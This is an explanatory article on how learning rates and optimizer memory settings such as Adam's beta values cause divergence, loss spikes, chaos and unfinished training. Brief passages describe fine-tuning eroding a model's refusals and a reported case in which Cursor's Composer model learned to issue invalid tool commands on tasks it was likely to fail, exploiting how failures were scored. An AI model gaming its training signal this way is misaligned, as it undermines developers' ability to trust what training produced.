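# Could an AI System Go Wrong by Accident Through a Badly Chosen Learning Rate?

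## What are learning rates and memory parameters, and what counts as going wrong?

An AI system can go wrong by accident if someone chooses a learning rate or memory parameter badly. Usually the training run visibly fails or the model ends up weaker than it should have been. But a bad setting can also change how a model behaves while leaving it capable, and ordinary training measurements may not show the change.

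Most current AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic whose output depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for good values of those weights. It relies on two quantities. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and training tries to reduce it. The gradient gives the direction and steepness in which the loss changes as each weight changes. The simplest way to turn a gradient into a better weight is the rule that Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, gives for a single training step:

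new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards higher loss. The learning rate scales the change made at each step.

Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a delivery will take by multiplying the distance in kilometres by a single weight, which starts at 1. A 2-kilometre delivery took 8 minutes, but the model predicted 2. If the loss is the squared error, the loss is 36 and the gradient is −24, so the weight should increase towards the correct value of 4. With the data, loss function and gradient fixed, the result of the next step depends only on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 2.2, the prediction becomes 4.4 minutes and the loss drops to about 13. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight moves to 1.024 and the loss barely changes. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight jumps to 8.2,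 the prediction overshoots to 16.4 minutes and the loss rises to about 71, because 0.3 is above this problem's stability threshold, the learning rate beyond which errors grow from step to step instead of shrinking.

Real training repeats this for many thousands of steps, and each step normally uses the average gradient over a batch of examples. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, meaning that people choose it, directly or through a search procedure, whereas training finds the weights. Bengio calls the choice "crucial". Smith (2018), in *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters*, described setting hyperparameters as "a black art" and judged that most training runs of the time used suboptimal ones. Practice has improved since then, but nobody can calculate the right value from the problem in advance, as one can with a single weight.

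### Memory parameters

A memory parameter is any setting that determines how long past information continues to have an effect. Memory parameters include settings for the averages an optimizer keeps, for writing and forgetting inside some networks, and for stores of past experience.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gradients from single batches are noisy, so most optimizers smooth them with a running average:

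new average = beta × old average + (1 − beta) × new gradient

Adam, the best-known optimizer for large models, keeps two such averages and so has two memory parameters, beta1 and beta2. A beta close to 1 means a long memory. Each gradient's influence is multiplied by beta at every later step, so the total influence of all gradients, relative to the newest one, is 1 + beta + beta² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − beta). The average therefore behaves roughly like a plain average over the last 1/(1 − beta) steps, which is about 10 steps for a beta of 0.9 and about 1,000 for a beta of 0.999. *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam* (2026) uses the same expression and calls it the memory horizon.

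At either of those values, gradients older than the horizon still account for a little over a third of the total influence, so the horizon is not a sharp cutoff. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures the half-life, the number of steps after which a gradient's influence has halved, which is about 6.6 steps for a beta of 0.9 and 693 for 0.999. Both describe the same fading, but the half-life is always shorter, by roughly a third.

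Both are measured in steps, so an engineer can go wrong by changing the batch size and leaving beta alone. If each step processes eight times as many examples as before, a beta of 0.999 still spans about 1,000 steps, but those steps now cover eight times as much data. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) recommends correcting for this by raising beta to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one. Here that gives 0.999 to the eighth power, or about 0.992, which spans about 125 steps and so covers the original amount of data. The experiments in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), on a small model of 30 million weights, support the correction for beta2. Holding its half-life constant in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) worked better across batch sizes than holding beta2 itself constant. However, the usual beta1 of 0.9 worked well without any correction,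 so the rule does not apply in every case.

Some networks keep a running summary of the text they are processing, and write and forget settings control how that summary changes. One example is Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). Its summary is a table of numbers that links keys to values, as a phone book links names to numbers. For every token, the network computes a forget gate, which shrinks everything in the table by some factor between 0 and 1, and a write strength, which sets how far a new value replaces the old one under the same key. In the simplest case, if the table holds 10 under some key, the new value is 20 and nothing fades, a write strength of 0.5 leaves 15 and a write strength of 1 leaves 20. Yang and colleagues show that this write is a step of gradient descent on the error of the stored value, with the write strength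 as its learning rate. The look-back rule also applies here, so a forget gate that stayed at 0.99 would keep old entries for about 100 tokens. The network learns during training how to compute these values from the text, rather than having an engineer set them, so a bad value is usually a product of the design or the training.

The simplest memory parameter is the size of a store of past experience. Some systems save earlier examples in such a store and mix them into later training, a technique called replay. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* lists replay among the main strategies against catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites earlier learning. If a store holds 100,000 records, gains 1,000 an hour and discards the oldest, it reaches back 100 hours, and anything older is no longer replayed.

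### Four outcomes

"Going wrong" covers outcomes that differ a great deal in how much harm they do and in how easily anyone notices them.

Training diverges when the loss rises and does not recover. The delivery model would diverge if training continued at a learning rate of 0.3, because each step lands further from the right answer than the last. Divergence is common, partly because good learning rates are close to bad ones. Bengio's rule of thumb puts the best learning rate within about a factor of 2 of the largest one that avoids divergence, and an engineer who wants fast training has a reason to work near that limit. Divergence wastes time and computing power, but the resulting model is usually so plainly broken that nobody would release it.

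A loss spike is a sudden, sharp rise in the loss that may turn into divergence. If the loss comes back down over the following steps, the run may have lost only some time. While the loss is still climbing, a spike that will recover can look exactly like the start of divergence, so engineers have to decide whether to wait or stop the run.

With some settings, the loss falls smoothly but levels off somewhat higher than it would have with better ones, so the finished model is worse even though the curve never looks alarming. *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam* gives an idea of the size of this effect from 11 experiments on images and language, in which beta1 and beta2 were set to the same value. The best single value for all the runs was 0.944. Fitting beta to the length of each run instead brought every run within 1% of the best validation loss (the loss on data held back from training)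 found for that run, and cut the largest gap by a third. The largest gap with the fixed value was therefore at most about 1.5%. This compares a good setting with a slightly better one, so a careless choice could raise the loss much more. A gap of 1.5% shows up only if someone trains the same model again with other settings, and few would pay to do that for a very large model.

The remaining outcome is a capable model that behaves differently from what its developers intended. It writes and reasons as well as before, but it may have stopped refusing requests that it used to refuse. The obvious way this could happen is catastrophic forgetting. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests changes the same weights as the training that makes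 it capable, with no barrier between the two. Further training that changes the weights too much can therefore erode the refusals. The loss may not reveal this, because it only measures errors on the examples in use. If those contain no harmful requests, the loss can fall throughout training while the refusals disappear. The paper's example, a coding assistant that grows more permissive over six months of use, is hypothetical, so it shows how this can happen but not how often it does. Of the four outcomes, this one matters most for safety, because the model works well enough for people to rely on it.

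### Other causes of the same harm

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are "not careful about the learning process", or make other implementation errors. But none of the paper's five research problems concerns learning rates or memory settings. Two are about badly specified objectives, one about objectives that are impractical to check often, one about exploration, and one about unfamiliar conditions.

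*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents from misuse, in which people cause harm deliberately, and from misalignment, in which the system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. With a badly chosen learning rate, only intent separates an accident from malice. An engineer who sabotaged a run with an absurd learning rate would produce the same weights as one who set the same rate by misplacing a decimal point.

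A badly chosen objective is easier to confuse with a mis-set learning process, because careful people with good intentions can make either mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts how OpenAI, while training its language model GPT-2, accidentally flipped a plus to a minus in the reward function, the formula that scores the model's outputs. The staff were asleep while the training ran and noticed the error only once it had finished. Nothing was wrong with the learning rate, but the flipped sign meant that training efficiently pushed the model in the wrong direction.

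In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a more recent case from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Cursor's training process originally threw out every example in which its Composer model had issued an invalid command to a tool. The model was therefore never penalized for invalid commands, and it learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A lower learning rate would probably only have delayed the problem.

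Those cases suggest a test. If changing only the learning rate or the memory setting, with the same data and objective, makes the failure go away, the learning process was at fault. The delivery model's failure at 0.3 meets this test, since a rate of 0.05 fixes it. If someone had recorded the delivery as 80 minutes instead of 8, the fault would lie in the data, and no learning rate would help. Even a well-chosen one would take the weight steadily to 40, ten times the correct value.

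The test does not always identify a single cause. One false record among thousands does little damage at a low learning rate, because later records outweigh it, but much more at a high one. In the second case, the false record and the high rate both contribute to the harm, and correcting either would have limited it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for such combined causes when it recommends that investigators trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or "their interaction", and it warns against automatically blaming the objective.

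### Training and use

Most released language models have fixed weights, so the learning rate affects them only before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Gabe Goodhart of IBM gives the commercial reason for fixed weights in his company's article: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Developers may collect users' feedback and train a new version on it, but they do this separately and can test the new version before releasing it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The weights also stay the same when a chatbot recalls a user's name, because the product has looked up the name in stored text and added it to the model's input.

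Current AI systems' inability to learn autonomously protects against accidents of this kind, because people can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that stays the same during testing, before the public uses it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, treat this inability as a basic limitation and propose an architecture modelled on human and animal learning.

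Some products make that interval much shorter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and gather the data for the next training step. Jain notes that most other providers release a new model only every few months. By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar process for Composer, the larger model with the broken commands, and releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. Each version of these models is still fixed while it serves users, but the effects of a badly chosen learning rate could reach the public the same day if the tests missed them.

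Researchers have gone further and built models that change some of their weights while in use, a method called test-time training. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) let one set of matrices in an otherwise ordinary language model keep updating as it reads. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counted 87 papers on such methods and called the field fast-growing. In these models, a learning rate acts during use. The write strength in Gated DeltaNet also acts during use, but it changes only the running summary, not the trained weights. Companies have been slower to adopt lasting weight updates. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 commentary on more than 20 start-ups, finds that saved memories and revised instructions are arriving first because people can inspect and reverse them.

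The most common exception is fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on a smaller and more specific set of data. Anyone who does this starts the learning process again with a learning rate they choose, often without the original developer's tests.

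## Why does a learning rate that is too high or too low spoil training?

If the learning rate is too high, each step overshoots the best value and leaves the weights farther from it than before. If it is too low, training ends before the model has learned what it could. The highest safe learning rate depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

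### The stability threshold

The simplest loss with curvature is a bowl with a single weight:

L = ½λθ²

Here θ (theta) is the distance of the weight from its best value, so θ is the error, and λ (lambda) is the curvature. The gradient is λθ. With a learning rate of η (eta), one training step gives

new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

Every step therefore multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be positive and below the stability threshold, 2/λ. At exactly 2/λ the factor is −1, and the weight jumps back and forth between two points forever.

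Suppose the curvature is 10 and the starting error is 1, so the threshold is 0.2. A learning rate of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.5, which halves the error at every step. A learning rate of 0.19 gives a factor of −0.9, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the best value, but 10% closer. At 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and the weight lands 10% further away each time. After 50 steps the error is about 117 times as large as at the start, and the loss, which depends on the square of the error, is nearly 14,000 times as large. With a learning rate of 0.001, the factor is 0.99, so training is stable but takes about 69 steps to halve the error. The delivery model in the previous section has a curvature of 8 and therefore a threshold of 0.25, which is why a learning rate of 0.3 failed.

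With only one weight, engineers would have no reason to go near the threshold, because a learning rate of 0.1 would make the factor zero and reach the best value in a single step. But a network has many weights, and its loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. If a second direction has a curvature of 0.01 and both directions share a learning rate of 0.05, which works well in the steep direction, the error in the shallow direction takes about 1,386 steps to halve. Even at 0.19 it takes about 365. Because the steep direction limits the learning rate and the shallow one determines how long training takes, engineers have a good reason to work close to the threshold. Momentum, which averages past gradients, moves the threshold but doesn't remove it.

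### Curvature that changes during training

Unlike the bowl's curvature, the curvature of a real network's loss changes as the weights change. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, which researchers call sharpness. They computed each gradient from all the training examples so that random variation between batches could not affect the measurements.

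In one run, they trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with a learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, training should become unstable once the curvature passes 2/0.01, or 200. The curvature rose steadily to that level. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the steepest direction by growing amounts, as they would in the bowl, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the curvature hovered at or just above 200.

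Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in many kinds of network, including a transformer, the design behind today's language models. To check that the learning rate was holding the curvature down, they lowered the rate partway through a run, which raised the curvature limit from 200 to 300. The curvature immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit.

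Why the curvature tends to rise remains unexplained, but there is a good account of why it stops, which a small change to the bowl illustrates. The curvature becomes a second weight, s, so the loss is ½sθ². The gradient with respect to s is ½θ², which is never negative, so every step lowers s, and a larger error lowers it faster. Suppose s starts at 10 and the error at 1, with the learning rate of 0.21 that made training diverge on the fixed bowl. The error grows to 1.1, 1.19, 1.25 and 1.27, while s falls to 9.90, 9.77, 9.62 and 9.46. The limit at this learning rate is 2/0.21, or about 9.52, so after four steps the curvature is below the limit and the error starts to shrink. The curvature eventually settles at about 8.5.

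*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the same feedback in real networks, building on earlier work by Damian. If the weights swing a distance x along the steepest direction, the gradient gains two terms. One is proportional to x and pushes the weights back across the valley. It changes sign with each swing, so it averages to zero over many steps. The other is ½x² times the gradient of the curvature. Since x² is positive on both sides, this term doesn't average out, and training steadily lowers the curvature as well as the loss. Larger swings lower the curvature faster. When the curvature is near 2/η, this effect balances its tendency to rise.

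From this they derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights, called the central flow, which closely predicted long stretches of training in several kinds of network. The derivation is informal and covers only training that uses all the data at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had already found that with small batches the curvature does not always settle at a fixed value, let alone one that can be calculated from the learning rate, though higher learning rates still lead to lower curvature.

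Curvature also rises in language models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics of LLMs*, estimated curvature by finding the smallest learning rate that would raise the loss at the next step. They report rising curvature in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. In smaller language models they trained with a version of Adam, curvature fell as the learning rate rose at the start, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate came down. The threshold has a different formula under Adam, but the curvature still adjusted to the learning rate.

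A learning rate can also be above the threshold from the first step. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case in a simple two-layer network. If the curvature at the start is λ, a learning rate η below 2/λ leads to ordinary training. Between 2/λ and 4/λ, the loss first grows exponentially while the curvature drops. Once the curvature is below 2/η, the loss comes down again and training settles in a flatter region than a lower rate would have reached. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. Above 4/λ, each step raises the curvature, so the loss keeps growing and training diverges.

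With a starting curvature of 10, the catapult range would run from 0.2 to 0.4. In practical networks with ReLU, a common rule that sets negative signals inside the network to zero, the upper limit was nearer 12/λ, or 1.2 in this example. The experiments used wide networks and a squared-error loss, so these limits can't be applied directly to language models. But the experiments do show that a sharp early rise in the loss can be part of a successful run. In practical networks, the whole episode usually takes place within about the first 100 steps.

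So 2/λ, with the curvature λ measured at the start of training, isn't a hard limit on a neural network's learning rate. The rate is too high when the curvature can't fall far enough or fast enough for training to stabilize, and nobody can predict that point from the starting curvature alone.

### Chaos at high learning rates

Even a run that recovers may become unpredictable along the way. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa studied this in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), which appeared in *Physical Review Research* in 2026.

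The loss ¼w⁴ − ½w² has two valleys, with minima at w = −1 and w = 1. The curvature at each minimum is 2, so the stability threshold for the learning rate is 1. At low learning rates, the weight settles in one of the valleys. As the rate increases past the threshold, the weight first alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and so on, until its path becomes chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting point soon leads to a very different path.

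Researchers looked for chaos in networks by training almost identical copies of a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using all the training images at every step. The copies differed only by random changes of up to one part in 100 million in each weight. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between copies roughly doubled at each step for about the first 30 steps. This sensitivity set in at learning rates between 1 and 10 and did not appear at far lower rates, such as the conventional 0.01.

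The network still learned when training was chaotic. It reached 90% accuracy on new images in the fewest steps at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly every starting point led to chaotic training. At extremely high rates, it did not seem to learn anything useful. Jiménez-González and colleagues found a similar pattern with other data and other small networks, and the curvature again approached 2/η near the rates at which the networks learned fastest. So near the best learning rate, two runs with the same settings can end up with quite different weights if they differ in any other way, however slight.

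The study measured how quickly a network reached a set accuracy, which was only 30% in the test on CIFAR-10. It did not compare how good the networks eventually became or cover training on small batches, which adds randomness of its own. It therefore supports using high learning rates, within limits, to save time, but provides little evidence about whether they produce better models.

### Are flatter solutions better?

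Many researchers have thought that a high learning rate helps a model generalise, meaning that it does better on examples it has not seen. They argue that training with a high learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature is well above 2/η, so it ends in a flatter region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. The loss surface for new data differs a little from the one for the training data, and this difference should harm a model in a flat region less.

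There is good evidence that higher learning rates lead to flatter solutions, at least until training breaks down, but the evidence that flatter solutions are better is much more mixed. In favour of flatter solutions, Lewkowycz and colleagues often found the best test accuracy in the catapult range, and *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports the same for networks whose layers only multiply and add. But a high learning rate changes more than the flatness of the solution, so these results don't establish that flatness improved the accuracy.

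In *Flatland*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) pushed the idea to its extreme. At every step, their method doubled or halved the learning rate to find roughly the largest one that still met a condition for convergence, while allowing the loss to rise temporarily. In some runs, the network reached the lowest curvature mathematically possible and got stuck there, which shows that flatter is not always better.

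For a network that sorts images into K categories with a squared-error loss, that minimum is 2/K, or 0.2 with ten categories. The loss in the failed ten-category runs stayed at about 0.09, which is the loss of a network that gives every category a value of 0.1 whatever the image. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons output about zero. The gradients for the inner layers were tiny, so those layers could not learn useful features. The failed runs had typically reached this region within the first 100 steps.

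Limiting the learning rate slightly let many of the runs that had failed reach a low training loss and good test accuracy, in slightly sharper regions. A learning rate of η holds the curvature near 2/η, so keeping η below K leaves room for a curvature just above 2/K. Most of these tests used only 5,000 training images, and Galli and colleagues say that larger experiments are needed to confirm the results on test accuracy. The original failed runs show that training can enter regions that are too flat too early. Because those runs never learned their training data, it remains unclear from them whether the flatter of two fully trained models is usually better.

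*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found in large experiments that standard techniques for improving generalisation often produced sharper solutions, and that these could be more accurate and more robust. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) proved that even in a simple class of bowl-shaped problems, a flat solution can do very badly on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that flatness doesn't guarantee good performance on new data.

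Curvature depends on how a network stores what it has learned. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct value of ab is 1. With an input of 1 and a loss of ½(ab − 1)², the curvature at a correct solution is a² + b². If both weights are 1, the curvature is 2. If a is 10 and b is 0.1, the curvature is about 100. Both networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, yet the second is about 50 times as sharp. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) lists this kind of rescaling among the objections to many measures of flatness.

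According to *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025), training at a high learning rate can flatten the loss, bringing its curvature down to 2/η, either by making the network's output vary more smoothly or by making its predictions more confident. With the logistic loss, a common loss for sorting examples into categories, very confident correct predictions leave the loss almost flat whether or not the network will handle new examples well. The paper proves that flatness helps when confidence is low, so flatness may still matter in combination with other properties. However, raising the learning rate only to get a flatter model doesn't guarantee a better one.

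### Learning rates that are too low

The most certain harm from a low learning rate is wasted computing. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues calculated the amount for a standard image network trained on the full CIFAR-10 data. When they followed the path that training would take with extremely small steps, the curvature rose from about 6 to 2,228. To stay below the threshold throughout, the learning rate would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network reached the same 99% training accuracy in 329 steps. The lower rate would therefore have required about 50 times as much computing. The gap is not this large for every network, but the calculation explains why engineers accept some instability.

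If the number of steps is fixed in advance, as it often is, a low learning rate leaves the learning unfinished. Suppose the errors in the two directions from earlier, with curvatures of 10 and 0.01, start at 1 and 30, so that each contributes about half of a total loss of 9.5. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.19, the loss is down to 0.1. After 1,000 steps at 0.001, the error in the steep direction is almost zero, but the error in the shallow direction has only fallen to 29.7, and the loss is still 4.4. Most of that drop came in the first few hundred steps. After that, the loss curve looks almost level, and an engineer could easily conclude that the model has learned all it can.

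The usual way to check is to train again at a higher rate, but a comparison partway through training can mislead. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers on language models and found that the ranking of two optimizers could flip during training as the learning rate came down. They therefore recommend comparing optimizers at the end of training. When they tuned the settings carefully, newer optimizers also had a smaller advantage over AdamW, the usual version of Adam, so some of the progress credited to new methods apparently came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW.

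Low learning rates may also produce models that generalise worse, even when they fit the training data. Lewkowycz and colleagues cite several studies in which a high initial rate led to better performance than a low one. In their own main example, they trained an image network at many rates and found the highest test accuracy in the catapult range. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every run had the same number of steps, so the runs at low rates may have done worse partly because they had not finished learning. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to continue the low-rate runs until they fit the training data as well as the others did. For a large model, this would require the extra computation that a higher learning rate is meant to avoid.

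## How can an optimizer's memory of past gradients cause a failure?

Adam divides every step by a running average of how large recent gradients have been. If gradients have been shrinking for a while, that average can fall so low that each step overshoots, and if the average covers many past steps, it is slow to rise again. The loss then spikes, even though the learning rate has not changed.

### Adam's two averages

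Adam treats each weight separately. At every step it updates its two running averages, m for the gradient g and v for the square of g:

new m = beta1 × old m + (1 − beta1) × g

new v = beta2 × old v + (1 − beta2) × g²

new weight = old weight − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early in training, so at step t Adam uses the corrected values m̂ = m / (1 − beta1ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − beta2ᵗ). The corrections fade as training goes on, until m̂ and v̂ are nearly equal to m and v.

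Beta1 determines how long a past gradient affects the direction of the step, and beta2 determines how long its size affects the size of the step. Epsilon is a small constant that keeps the result of the division from becoming too large when v is close to zero. The usual defaults are 0.9 for beta1, 0.999 for beta2 and 10⁻⁸ for epsilon.

The division cancels the scale of the gradient. If a weight's gradient stays at 1,000, m and √v are both 1,000, so the weight moves by exactly η per step. If the gradient stays at 0.001, the weight still moves by almost exactly η. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute much of Adam's success to this cancellation in *SoftSignSGD(S3)*. Gradients in a transformer differ enormously between layers, and with plain gradient descent, a learning rate that is safe for the largest gradients would barely move weights with much smaller ones.

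The drawback is that the effective learning rate, η/√v, rises whenever gradients shrink, as they normally do when training goes well.

### A spike on a simple bowl

For a bowl with a curvature of 1 and no momentum, the effective learning rate has to stay below 2, the threshold from the previous section. Averaging the gradients raises this limit. At the threshold, the weight jumps back and forth across the minimum, so the gradient changes sign at every step and mostly cancels out in m. What remains is the newest gradient times (1 − beta1)/(1 + beta1), or one nineteenth of it when beta1 is 0.9. The effective learning rate can therefore be 19 times higher, and instability begins when

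η/√v > 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38

With a learning rate of 0.001, this happens once √v drops below about 0.000026.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on such a bowl in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*. They set Adam's beta1 to 0.9 and beta2 to 0.99. Even at learning rates far below 2, where plain gradient descent converges, the loss fell steadily and then shot up. Whatever the learning rate, η/√v had reached about 38 just before the spike, so a lower learning rate only delayed the spike until √v had fallen further. In another run, they used a learning rate of 0.001 and raised epsilon to 0.001, so the effective rate could never exceed 1. Adam then converged to a loss as low as 10⁻³⁰⁰, which also ruled out rounding errors as the cause of the spikes.

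Crossing the threshold does not necessarily cause a spike, because the effective learning rate falls again if v rises as soon as gradients start to grow. But v rises only when the newest squared gradient is larger than v. After a long decline, the gradient may be far below √v, so it can grow for some time before v starts to rise.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and beta2 is 0.99 in the bowl without momentum, where the limit is 2. √v has just fallen to the threshold of 0.0005, while the error and gradient are only 0.000001. The error now starts to grow, but for about 37 steps it is too small to affect v, which keeps falling by 1% a step. The effective rate climbs from 2 to 2.4, so the error grows faster and faster. Then the gradient exceeds √v and v begins to rise, but it takes another six steps to bring the effective rate back below 2. By then the error is about 2,300 times as large as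 at the start, and the loss about 5 million times as large. For most of this time each step is much smaller than the learning rate, but it still overshoots because the error is even smaller.

Bai and colleagues divide this sequence into five stages. In the first, the loss falls steadily, and in the second, v decays as the gradients shrink. In the third, the effective rate crosses the threshold and the loss rises while v is still decaying. In the fourth, the gradients become large enough to raise v, and in the fifth, the effective rate is back below the threshold and the loss falls again. In their own run with momentum, the spike began at step 782 and v kept falling until step 845. They proved that the five stages occur on the bowl without momentum, given a suitable starting point and a long enough memory. They also proved that several common ways of gradually lowering the learning rate cannot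 keep this version stable forever if beta2 is close enough to 1.

Two comparisons support this account. With beta1 at 0.6 and beta2 at 0.5, v followed the gradients closely, and the loss showed only small oscillations around the threshold, like those at the edge of stability. AdaGrad, an older optimizer that adds up all past squared gradients, did not spike, because its effective learning rate can only fall. So this kind of spike requires an average that fades, but too slowly to follow the gradient.

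### Spikes in real networks

A bowl with one weight exaggerates the problem, because its gradient can shrink almost to zero. In ordinary training, random differences between batches keep most gradients well above zero. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for the same sequence in networks.

In one experiment, a small two-layer network was trained with Adam on a 50-dimensional function, using all the data at every step and a beta2 of 0.999. The ordinary curvature soon levelled off. The effective curvature, which accounts for Adam's division and momentum, kept rising as v, the running average of squared gradients, decayed. The effective curvature passed the stability threshold at step 179, but the loss did not spike until step 184.

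The delay arises because the loss rises only when the increase along steep directions exceeds the decrease along the others. Suppose plain gradient descent has a learning rate of 0.01, which makes any direction with a curvature above 200 unstable. One direction has a curvature of 300 and a gradient of 0.1, and another has a curvature of 1 and a gradient of 1. The gradient in the steep direction doubles in size at every step, but at first it is so small that the total loss still falls. After four steps it has reached 1.6, and the next step raises the loss.

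Bai and colleagues turned this into a predictor of spikes. Instead of the largest curvature in any direction, they measure the curvature along the gradient:

curvature along the gradient = gᵀHg / (gᵀg)

Here g is the list of all the gradients and H is the table of curvatures, adjusted for Adam. In the two-direction example, the curvature along the gradient is an average of 300 and 1, weighted by the squared gradients. It starts at about 4 and exceeds 200 after four steps. In another small network trained with Adam, the largest curvature passed the threshold at ten steps, but there were only seven spikes, and each came when the curvature along the gradient had also passed the threshold.

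Random batches make the predictor less reliable. In a transformer with about 10 million weights, trained on artificial reasoning sequences, single readings crossed the threshold without a spike following. The team then required three consecutive readings above the threshold, and this rule matched all seven spikes in the run. They designed the rule after examining the same run, so the perfect match is weaker evidence than it would be on a new run. The rule also uses the reading from the following step, so it confirms an instability slightly late. The behaviour of v is more persuasive. Before each spike, v in the affected layers shrank to 0.999003 of its previous value at each step. This is almost exactly the beta2 of 0.999, as expected when new gradients contribute almost nothing to v.

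Their largest test was a transformer with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of text with a beta2 of 0.999, 0.9 or 0.85. At 0.999 the loss spiked several times, and lower values led to fewer spikes. In one spike they examined closely, gradients in some layers had shrunk beforehand, and the curvature along the gradient then exceeded the threshold. The spikes occurred even though the runs used gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size. The team published loss curves for the three settings but no spike counts, so it is hard to judge how much lowering beta2 helped. They acknowledge that their proofs cover only the one-weight bowl and that measuring the curvature takes a lot of computation in models much above 200 million weights.

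Even someone who correctly predicts a spike can't tell from the prediction how much harm it will do. In small transformers trained on 1,800 sequences, Bai and colleagues found that some spikes had no lasting effect. After others, the loss on new data improved quickly, apparently because the model had been memorising its training data. Some spikes left the model worse on new data even though its training loss recovered, and in the worst cases neither loss recovered. The curvature along the gradient had crossed the threshold in all of these cases.

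### When gradients jump

The average can also become out of date when the gradients change suddenly. This may happen when training reaches unfamiliar data, or when a system learns from its own actions and a change in its behaviour changes its training data.

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, so v is 1 and each step equals the learning rate. The next gradient is 100. With a beta2 of 0.999, v becomes 0.999 + 0.001 × 10,000, or about 11, and √v is about 3.3. Ignoring momentum, the step is 100/3.3, about 30 times the normal size. With a beta2 of 0.95, v becomes about 501 and √v about 22.4, so the step is about 4.5 times the normal size.

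Momentum makes these steps smaller, because m also takes time to respond. With a beta1 of 0.9 and a beta2 of 0.999, the first step after the jump is 3.3 times the normal size. But if the gradient stays at 100, m catches up faster than √v does, and the twelfth step is 6.6 times the normal size. Peng and colleagues proved that with these settings no step can exceed about 7.27 times the learning rate. Any one weight rarely takes a step that large, but a large model has billions of weights, and they argue that a few extreme steps can disrupt the rest. With a beta2 of 0.95, their formula puts the limit at about 1.2 times the learning rate, so momentum and a shorter memory together almost eliminate oversized steps.

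Engineers can also push a run over the threshold by raising the learning rate during training. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that increases the batch size during training and raises the learning rate by the square root of the same factor, so doubling the batch raises the learning rate by 41% in one step. In the paper's runs, on language models with 3 to 32 billion weights, the loss sometimes spiked at these changes and recovered within a few steps. The paper's explanation is that v still reflects the earlier gradients, so the effective step exceeds the threshold until v catches up. To limit this effect, the system never more than doubles the batch size at once.

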